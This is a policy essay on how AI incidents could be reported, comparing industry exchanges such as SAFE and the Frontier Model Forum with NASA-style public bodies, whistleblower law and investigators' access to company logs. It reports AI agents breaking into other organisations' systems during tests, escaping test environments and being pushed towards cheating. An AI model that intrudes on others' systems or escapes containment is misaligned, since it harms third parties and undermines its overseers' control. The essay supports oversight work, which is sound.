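Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement in March 2025. It took some legal work, since rivals who exchange information have to protect their intellectual property and stay within antitrust law. Members may share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
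- threats from people trying to get into a model or tamper with it, and the methods they use;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking, help with biological weapons or acting autonomously.

These categories cover what attackers might do to a model and what a model might be able to do, but they don't obviously cover a company's own mistakes. A mistyped firewall rule is a weakness in how a company runs its tests, so a member could reasonably decide that it had nothing to share. Anthropic's attacks would fit more easily, as evidence of a dangerous capability.

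Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, including improving safeguards, evaluations and incident response plans. All nine concern safety and security, but they don't include warning anyone outside the Forum. A member that learned of a rival's mistake could check its own systems, but it would have no clear right to alert a small developer about to make the same mistake.

The Forum writes that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gives no examples or numbers, so outsiders can't check the claim. Two disclosures in July cast some doubt on it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, and Anthropic's disclosure came ten days later. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting under CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, wrote that Anthropic had not been looking at its own logs until OpenAI's disclosure. If he is right,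 a public announcement prompted a check that 16 months of private exchange had not. The Forum could fairly answer that OpenAI had only just traced the attack to its own test and had little time to tell anyone privately.

The Forum hopes to admit more developers and is exploring how to share information with governments. It warns against exchanges in which sharing a fact triggers a legal duty to report it, because companies would then share less. Aviation follows a similar principle, since NASA keeps pilots' reports away from the FAA. But the ASRS form does not replace the reports that controllers must file, and the Forum's principle is sound only if companies likewise keep their legal duties to report. Otherwise a company could tell five rivals about an incident without telling the authorities.

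### A draft modelled on NASA

Nvidia and about two dozen other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure. On 4 August the alliance published the SAFE draft, written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, now runs the alliance. Hugging Face had just suffered the kind of incident the draft covers.

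Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the terms. Members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- gets into or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

They would also report certain near misses. The duty applies whatever the intent, so a company would have to report an incident even if its agent thought it was in a simulation. California required no report on the Hugging Face break-in, but SAFE would have required one from any member and would also have covered Anthropic's attacks.

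A member would warn the affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure. The member would then send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days and describe its fixes within 90. It would also have to keep the evidence, including the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, and the agent's permissions and credentials.

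The cybersecurity company that Anthropic's model attacked would therefore have heard directly from Anthropic. Everyone else would depend on the 30-day account, which is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company that expects a lawsuit could easily cite legal constraints to limit what it discloses.

All this assumes that Anthropic belonged to SAFE. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that the alliance listed more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the French developer Mistral, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds more applicants. Asked about OpenAI, he said only that several big companies had not signed up. The number of members does not make up for the absence of the two companies whose models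 caused the summer's best-known incidents.

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE is modelled on NASA's reporting system, ASRS, and compared the log of an agent's actions to a flight recorder. This mixes two institutions, since crash investigators read flight recorders, while ASRS collects people's accounts and does not verify them. Pilots can also write to NASA without asking their airline, but SAFE takes most of its reports from organisations. Independent researchers may take part, but that would not help the hypothetical engineer, whose employer would decide whether to report the firewall.

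SAFE also has no formal safe harbour, so companies lack the protection that pilots have. The alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but he was speaking within days of the draft's publication, before any company had had to file anything.

Cybersecurity companies' habit of sharing threat intelligence may not carry over to AI incidents. Threat intelligence usually describes what an attacker did to the company sharing it, whereas a SAFE report would describe what the company's own agent did to somebody else. American hospitals can send such accounts to a Patient Safety Organization because a federal law keeps them out of court. Without a similar law, a judge could probably order a SAFE member to hand over its report, along with the prompts and logs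 it had agreed to keep.

Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after this summer's disclosures. He adds that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, but nobody outside an AI company can watch its agents that way. A company whose near miss left no trace outside its own logs therefore has little reason to report it to SAFE.

The alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists SAFE as its current request for comments.

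### Who gets the lessons

The industry's best argument for running its own exchange is speed. The alliance had a draft two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while the federal government's voluntary practices for AI agents took until mid-October. CAISSI, the government's testing centre, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

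Companies also have expertise that a public office would struggle to match. Uber has given the alliance a tool that reconstructs the events that led to an agent's actions, and SiliconANGLE reports that Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that near misses will be the most valuable reports. An agent that probes a boundary and fails leaves no bug to patch and gets no news coverage, so other companies running similar agents never hear of it.

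The argument from trust is weaker. Members cannot fine one another, which removes one reason to keep quiet, but they compete. Weatherford conceded to Tech.eu that some members will always ask whether sharing is best for their company. He also described the alliance as a way for Nvidia to get ahead of Washington's debate on new laws. That gives Nvidia an interest in an exchange that looks good enough to make regulation seem unnecessary, though it doesn't make SAFE a bad idea.

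*Safe for Whom?* sets out the main objection. Its author, Gabriel Accascina, is a pilot and former United Nations official who once reported himself to NASA for clipping restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of his instructions. He wants industry to keep building, but he points out that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, which is a public body with no commercial stake in the outcome. Companies would run the exchange, and governments would attend as "non-controlling observers".

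Accascina worries that the lessons will stay with the members. NASA keeps each report confidential but opens its database and newsletter to everybody, and AI developers outside the alliance need the same access. He proposes that lessons be public by default, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The company concerned could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but could not decide alone what is safe to publish. This rule would suit SAFE well, and it is stricter on companies than the terms they gave most outside evaluators this year. Some lessons would still have to wait, because explaining how an agent broke out may reveal an attack that still works.

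He also argues that outsiders are hard to add later. In 1998 the US government began the process that created ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet addresses, and he says ICANN did not gain international legitimacy until 2016. The analogy is less worrying than he suggests, because internet addresses worked throughout those years. His point about definitions is stronger. By the end of a pilot phase, SAFE's members will have decided which near misses count and how to classify them, and their categories will reflect their own concerns.

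Security companies have a particular stake in SAFE because it would recommend controls based on what it learns from incidents. Cisco and CrowdStrike, which sell security products, helped to draft it. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor or industry segment will control the findings. That should stop one firm from promoting its own product, but it might not stop several from agreeing that most incidents call for more security software.

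### FLARE-AI's open door

Anyone can use FLARE-AI to report a flaw or an incident in any general-purpose AI system, without belonging to a particular group. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe how it works in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The first questions sort the report by type. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI does not accept child sexual abuse material, so it refers people who have found any to the proper authorities.

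The system then suggests recipients, including the developers whose models the flaw affects, security coordinators such as the federal agency CISA, and databases such as the AI Incident Database. The reporter chooses among them and can download the finished report. One form could replace a dozen, which is useful because an attack on one company's model often works on others too. The team developed the system with 49 experts from 32 organisations and consulted Anthropic and Google, among others.

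Of the four, only FLARE-AI could put a failure on the public record without a company's agreement, because a reporter can choose to send the report to an incident database. This is still mostly a plan, because only a few organisations have agreed to take reports directly and the builders are still connecting the rest.

The people who can file these reports are also the least likely to know about failures like Anthropic's. A researcher can see a chatbot's flaw by jailbreaking it, but nobody outside a company can see an agent misbehave on the company's own test machines. Victims are sometimes an exception. Hugging Face could have filed a report as soon as it caught the intruders, even though OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own test.

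The hypothetical engineer could also use FLARE-AI, but it would suit her badly. It selects the developer concerned as a recipient by default, so she would have to remove her employer from the list. It also has no analyst, as NASA does, to go through the details with her and remove the date that would identify her.

### A standards body without a regulator

The fourth arrangement, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set rules for the industry. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokerage firms under government oversight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar in July. According to TechCentral, AI companies would fund his body, Washington would back it, and independent technical experts would make up most of its board. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up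 to 30 days before release, and the government could later require models to pass the body's tests before they are sold in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this "FINRA for AI" with the "FAA for AI" that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants, a federal agency that could block releases from the start.

The companies have since dropped the government's role. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the talks on 15 September. Nine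 days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight that the three companies hoped to launch by early 2027.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of independent auditors, and that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. It isn't clear who would receive the incident reports or whether anyone outside the industry would see them.

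The planned Authority would have little in common with FINRA. Lawfare distinguishes bodies like FINRA from voluntary self-regulation by their statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The Authority would have no government overseer, and without a statute it could not make anyone join. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in its first round of evaluations. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has said that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". He argued that international standards bodies in banking worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them.

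The companies may still adopt Hassabis's majority-independent board, but they have not announced one. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that they approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive. They have also discussed scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though they may not have approached everyone on their list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but the Authority would certify auditors, a business close to METR's own, and set standards for OpenAI.

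The Authority's definition of an incident could matter well beyond its members. New York, California and Illinois can each, under certain conditions, accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of their own. If a federal agency adopted the Authority's definition and the states accepted it, three companies would in effect decide which of their failures state officials hear about. A wide definition would improve on California's, but a narrow one would be hard for outsiders to challenge because they would not know which incidents it left out.

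The companies will probably need auditors before the Authority can certify any. On 3 December the White House met signatories of its voluntary AI accord, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

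## What would a confidential AI reporting body outside the industry need?

A confidential AI reporting body outside the industry would need a recipient with no power to punish anyone, a law that stops employers from punishing people who report to the body, investigators who can obtain company records without the company's permission, and reviewers who understand the technology without depending on the companies. Researchers and legislators have proposed each of these, but no proposal clearly includes all four. Copying NASA's reporting system for pilots would provide the first but little of the rest.

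### What nine industries suggest about the receiver

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven design choices:

- its goal, learning or accountability;
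- who sends reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, security or people's rights;
- how close to harm an event must come, from a hazard to a near miss to an injury;
- whether the law requires reports;
- who knows the sender's name;
- what the receiver does afterwards, such as sharing lessons, auditing the company or punishing it.

Who receives the reports largely determines the rest of the design. In these industries, regulators usually run the systems in which companies must report, while agencies without regulatory powers run the non-punitive ones. Trust is one reason to keep a learning system separate from a regulator. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to hear about problems that make it look bad. The FAA was in that position before the 2025 collision over the Potomac, when controllers warned it about a helicopter route it had designed.

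A confidential body should add to compulsory reporting, not replace it, because regulators can compel companies to report and a learning system can't. A 2023 study that Wei and Heim cite found that making companies report data breaches to state Attorneys General cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole received 13% fewer complaints about breaches.

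NASA's success with confidential reporting by pilots has not carried over to American railways. NASA also runs the Federal Railroad Administration's close-call system, so railway workers had the same trusted receiver as pilots. But only 23 of 800 railroads took part, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Pilots can report to NASA whether or not their airlines approve, while the railway system needed companies to join. Britain's railways have had confidential reporting since 1996, so the problem was probably the American arrangement rather than something specific to railways.

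Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would volunteer more readily than railroads. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information. Harm from general-purpose models appears in many industries at once. Several FAA programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. Copying the FAA's close relations with airlines might also let the AI industry capture its overseer. Most of these are reasons not to wait for companies to volunteer, and they are weaker objections to a body that takes reports from individuals and doesn't need any company's consent.

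### The proposals

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public. It also recommends that the federal government set minimum requirements for everyone, because American states adopted a common list of serious medical events in different ways, which made national figures hard to compile. An independent agency would investigate the worst AI incidents, as the NTSB does for crashes.

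Croxton, Robusto and colleagues designed the voluntary part in *Message Incoming* (2024). Congress would create a reporting hub, probably at NIST, the standards agency, which doesn't regulate anyone. Anybody could report, and senders could choose to have only the hub's staff know their names. Employees would have legal protection against retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the idea in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025). The estimated cost was $10–25 million a year, and even the low end is as much as NIST's whole AI testing centre, CAISSI, gets now.

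The hub is neutral, like NASA, but lacks its discretion because staff could pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Staff would take steps to limit retribution against organisations that had volunteered incidents, but those steps are unspecified. Company lawyers would probably advise against volunteering incidents on these terms.

GovAI has less confidence in voluntary reporting. In its September 2026 brief, written after the Hugging Face break-in, it notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from company announcements, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It would make near misses reportable by law, require independent investigations of serious cases, specify which data developers must keep, improve methods of tracing an agent's actions to its source, and pilot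 safe harbours for candid early reports. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they had made them. The duty to report near misses needs a careful definition because there could be a great many of them. One estimate that Wei and Heim cite puts near misses in healthcare at up to 300 for every harmful event, and AI agents may produce them at a higher rate.

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in a letter for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, CNA reported. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents that would eventually become public. According to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), developers would have to report containment failures to the body, but the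 letter gives it no legal authority. Toby Walsh, a signatory, compared the proposal to the way the whole aviation industry learns from each accident, and said that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. The signatories partly agree: *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Reporting systems are best at fixing engineering failures, so LeCun's argument, if anything, supports having the registry.

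A better objection is that an international body would depend on governments, which can change their minds. Two days before the letter, the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency generally lets countries join its incident reporting system only after they have set up national ones. AI would probably also need national systems before an international one.

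Two bills in Congress would each create a national board to investigate cyber incidents. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes Senator Edward Markey's plan for a five-member board with no regulatory role, which could subpoena evidence and would publish its findings. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymised reporting system for near misses, open to individuals. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports on the ROOT CAUSE Act, which two House members introduced on 18 November. Its board would sit inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could not assign liability, and would have rules on conflicts of interest.

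| Proposal | Receiver | Could a lone employee report? | Power to obtain records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | An independent outside body | Yes | Left to a later design |
| Croxton and colleagues | Probably NIST | Yes | Follow-up questions |
| GovAI | State and EU authorities | Not among its recommendations | Developers must keep specified data |
| Markey's bill | A new federal board | Yes, about cybersecurity near misses | Subpoena |
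| Scientists' letter | A new international body | Not specified | None yet |

Markey's bill comes closest to the list at the top, but it is a long way from becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse.

### Few possible senders

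NASA's analysts can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands of others. This is much harder in AI. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that six companies train frontier models and each has twelve people who test them. If a tester sends a report and the body publishes a version of it, the tester is one of only 72 people.

| What readers learn | Possible senders | Chance that a random guess is right |
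|---|---|---|
| A tester at one of the companies wrote it | 6 × 12 = 72 | 1 in 72 |
| They also learn which company | 12 | 1 in 12 |
| They also learn which test, and three people worked on it | 3 | 1 in 3 |

Each detail multiplies the size of the group by the share of people who fit it: 72 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 3. The analyst's choice of which details to keep therefore matters. If she publishes the kind of test but leaves out the company, 18 people could have written the report, three at each of six companies. That number assumes all six companies run such tests. If only two do, the group shrinks to six.

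Those figures describe how easily strangers could identify a reporter. An employer will recognise its own failure when it reads about it, so it may have only twelve possible reporters, or three. If one of the three has already complained to her manager, the employer can conclude that she filed the report.

The body could publish only information that leaves at least, say, ten possible senders. The California Attorney General's annual report will similarly omit anything that could expose an employee. But the most serious failures often have the fewest witnesses, so a strict minimum would keep some of the most important reports from being published.

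Delaying publication would make a reporter slightly harder to identify. The body could hold a report until other companies had sent similar ones, then publish them together. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests letting companies anonymise and combine their own reports. But delay leaves everyone else exposed for longer, and a warning that arrives after six months may concern a model nobody uses any more. The body could privately alert other developers at once and publish later, though the alert would give the employer the same clue about who reported.

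A better method is to ask all six companies the same question, such as whether their test machines can reach the internet, so that the company concerned can't tell that one of its own staff prompted it. The body has to ask such questions routinely, because a single unusual one the week after an accident would reveal that someone had reported it. The other five companies also spend staff time answering, with no benefit unless they find that they have the same fault.

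The body could also take reports from more kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be similarly scattered among developers, the firms that build on their models, and users. If more people who had seen the same fault could report it, each would be harder to identify. But a company that rents a model has not seen its developer's internal tests, so including it would not help hide the tester in the example.

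None of this would hide an engineer from an employer determined to find her, so she needs legal protection.

### Protecting the person or the company

NASA's promise of confidentiality matters to a pilot because the FAA could otherwise suspend her certificate. An AI engineer, who has no certificate, is afraid of losing her job and of being sued for disclosing secrets, and no regulator can waive either. She needs a law that binds her employer, as Denmark's patient safety act binds hospitals.

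The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill still before Congress, would do part of this. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think it already meets most of the requirements for such a law, but warn that it could leave out evaluators under contract to test frontier models and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. A reporting body would also need a clause that names it as a recipient and prevents confidentiality agreements from blocking reports to it. Without that clause, an engineer who sent it her logs would be in the same position as one who sends them to METR today. A company would object that the clause lets staff hand its most valuable secrets to an agency that might leak them. The law could address this by limiting what the body may collect and punishing its staff for leaks. This would cost little, but companies would have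 to place a good deal of trust in the body.

Most safe harbours proposed for AI would protect the company rather than the individual who reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes shielding developers from liability arising from their participation in reporting and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. There is some evidence that legal protection encourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports, though they were individuals, not companies, and were predicting their own behaviour. Wei and Heim note that firms expecting litigation may also keep fewer records, which leaves investigators less to learn from.

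But a company has a weaker claim to immunity than the pilot, who gained nothing from misreading her altitude. A company may well gain from the hurried test that produced its near miss, and a waiver makes hurrying less risky. If the immunity covered the incident as well as the report, it would also have left Hugging Face, which had done nothing wrong, without a claim against OpenAI.

A reasonable compromise would bar courts from using the company's own account but still let a victim obtain the logs and question witnesses. American hospitals have a privilege of this kind, and they and their patients have spent years arguing in court about which documents it covers. Waivers of fines could apply only to near misses, with conditions like the FAA's. But the FAA refuses a waiver to anyone it has found in violation within the past five years, and that rule would need rethinking because a company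 running thousands of agents might lose its eligibility in a week.

GovAI wants to pilot safe harbours before they become permanent. That is sensible, but a pilot with half a dozen companies will produce few reports, so legislators may judge the pilot by how candid those reports look.

### Reviewers who know the companies too well

NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), from a US Commerce Department agency, recorded complaints that too few people could evaluate AI systems and that companies could capture the auditors they hired. The shortage makes capture more likely. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage, who founded a non-profit to promote outside audits, had spent seven years at OpenAI. He is also the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he wrote with staff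 of METR and Apollo Research, among many others. The group has rare expertise, but some of their employers would compete for the audits the paper recommends.

Other fields have tried several ways of coping with a small pool of experts.

| Remedy | Precedent | Cost | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods | Financial auditing | Recent leavers have to wait | Their knowledge dates quickly, and friendships outlast the wait |
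| Pooled money, with reviewers assigned | Pollution audits in Gujarat | A levy or a public budget | Whoever controls the pool gains influence |
| Mixed panels | Britain's medical tribunals | More people for each case | Lay members may defer to the only specialist |
| Reviewers from other fields | University experts in crash investigations | Time to learn the subject | They may miss what an insider would notice |
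| A board that oversees auditors | The American accounting board created after Enron collapsed | A new agency | It needs the same scarce experts |

Money is the easiest problem to fix. Many assessors are small and so can easily become dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Croxton and colleagues' plan for a hub, released another memo in September 2026 proposing a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them and assign them to audits. Anthropic, itself a company that would be reviewed, asks in its policy framework for pooled funding and for safeguards against developers shopping around for evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, an advocacy newsletter. But even a reviewer who gets the same fee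 whatever she finds, from a client she didn't choose, may have trained with the person she is reviewing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods in both directions, so that an auditor also has to wait before joining a company she has audited. This reduces the influence that the hope of a future job could have on her, which rules elsewhere mostly miss. The difficulty is that a specialist who has spent two years away from frontier models will know systems that the companies have since replaced, and she has to earn a living in the meantime. The body could pay her to wait, or assign her to cases about other companies.

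The body would need fewer AI specialists if it split each case into separate questions. In the invented case of the researcher whose director left nine test runs out of a published safety report, a security investigator who has never worked for an AI company could probably reconstruct from the logs what happened in those runs. Deciding whether those events make a run invalid does take an AI specialist. Financial auditors and judges regularly deal with questions like whether leaving the runs out misled readers. A panel of three could cover the case with one AI specialist.

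The panel could hear two specialists with ties to rival companies on whether a run was valid, much as the NTSB lets manufacturers, airlines and unions test one another's accounts. Rivals will point out each other's excuses, but they won't object to a lenient rule that would benefit every company, such as a generous definition of an invalid run. The outsiders on the panel would have to spot such rules themselves.

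### Records that belong to the developer

ASRS can work without verifying what pilots report partly because others can check a chart or a radar record. When an AI agent misbehaves on a company's test machines, the company may hold the only record. A reporting body without access to that record can only pass on an unconfirmed claim or do nothing.

According to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the administration in July to investigate the Hugging Face break-in with the help of independent auditors. The outsiders who were given access worked on OpenAI's terms. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities need powers to investigate because they often learn which details they need only after a serious event. They list questions that a short notice to a state office won't answer, such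 as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions pushed the agents towards cheating, how long the company took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. They also point out that the state laws are circular, because a company has to report deception only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and finding that out usually takes an investigation.

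A reporting body known for issuing subpoenas would receive fewer confidential reports, and companies would answer its subpoenas through their lawyers. American car makers gave regulators confusing answers when the rules on which safety documents they had to hand over were unclear, and one that had denied a safety problem later recalled cars for it. Aviation reduces these problems by dividing the work between two agencies. NASA collects confidential reports without any power to compel evidence, while the NTSB investigates accidents and has that power. The same division would suit AI, but the investigator would have to request a month of records at a time, preferably from several companies. If it demanded the logs of a single test a week after somebody reported it, the demand would reveal who had made the report.

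The power to demand records is useless if nobody kept them. SAFE, the exchange that Nvidia and other companies have drafted, lists nine categories of evidence that members must preserve. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, from a technology vendor's newsletter, rightly points out that such a list also limits which incidents the institution can detect, since it will miss any event that leaves none of the listed evidence. Dixon and Frase suggested something like a flight recorder, which might capture a snapshot of the model's technical data during an incident. They expected companies to object that this would expose proprietary data.

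Security is a stronger objection to collecting logs than secrecy from rivals, because a single archive from six frontier developers would attract foreign spies. Investigators could instead read the records at each company, without removing them. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to company mergers, in which a small team reads a rival's confidential files in an isolated "clean room" and takes no part in decisions the files might influence. The paper also suggests checking random samples of logs, which is roughly how METR tested whether OpenAI had given it the relevant transcripts. But if the company supplies the room and computers, it may be able to see which files the investigators open, and so learn what they suspect.

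Delaying publication would address some of these worries, because the body could wait until developers had fixed a vulnerability before explaining it. Software security already works this way. The scientists' registry would open "eventually", with no set date, so a company embarrassed by an entry could always find a reason to wait. A fixed period would be better, with extensions only if someone outside the company agrees that the danger remains.

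These obstacles make the accident investigator a better model for frontier AI than ASRS. ASRS learns from a large volume of small reports, which also makes it harder to identify who sent each one, and six companies can't produce that volume. The NTSB and England's health safety investigators study a few cases in depth and can compel people to hand over evidence. But an investigator with no confidential channel would hear mostly about failures that had already done visible harm, so AI would still need a small version of ASRS as well.

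### One concern, four routes

The invented engineer from earlier, whose test machines had an internet connection for forty hours, might discover that the faulty firewall rule came from a template that a cloud provider gives to all its customers. Other developers would then probably have the same security hole.

She tries her company's internal hotline first. Compliance staff pass the report to the right team, which corrects the rule on the company's own machines, and then close the case. Everyone has behaved well, but the warning doesn't leave the company, because nobody there has a duty to tell its rivals and telling the provider would mean explaining how the company found out.

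An industry exchange could share it more widely, but she can't submit it herself. Only member companies report under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which might not cover a firewall template. SAFE might count the connection as a near miss, but her company would have to be a member and choose to file. Both options depend on the manager who wanted to say nothing until after the product launch.

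Anyone can report an incident to California's emergency office through its public portal. But the office isn't required to review these reports, and it has no clear power to demand logs. It sends anonymised summaries to the Legislature and the Governor rather than to security staff who could act on them.

A public body like ASRS would handle this report best. An analyst would phone the reporter, ask whether the template had since changed, and remove the company, the test and the dates. The alert would need to mention only the template, which staff at any of the provider's customers could have noticed, so the group of possible senders is unusually large. The provider and the other developers would have the warning within days, and the developers could check their own machines the afternoon it arrived.

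The alert then stalls at the provider, which can reply that its template is fine, or not reply. The body cannot order a correction. An investigation board could ask for the template's history, but under the ROOT CAUSE Act a majority of its members would first have to vote to open a case about a weekend when nothing happened. England requires its hospitals to act on national patient safety alerts. A lighter duty might be enough here. The recipient of an alert would have 30 days to tell the body in writing what it had changed, or why it had changed nothing, and a separate regulator would deal with those that ignored the deadline. An alert with legal force can still fail, as the misplaced feeding tubes in English hospitals show. But the provider's customers could read its answer and decide whether to keep using the template.
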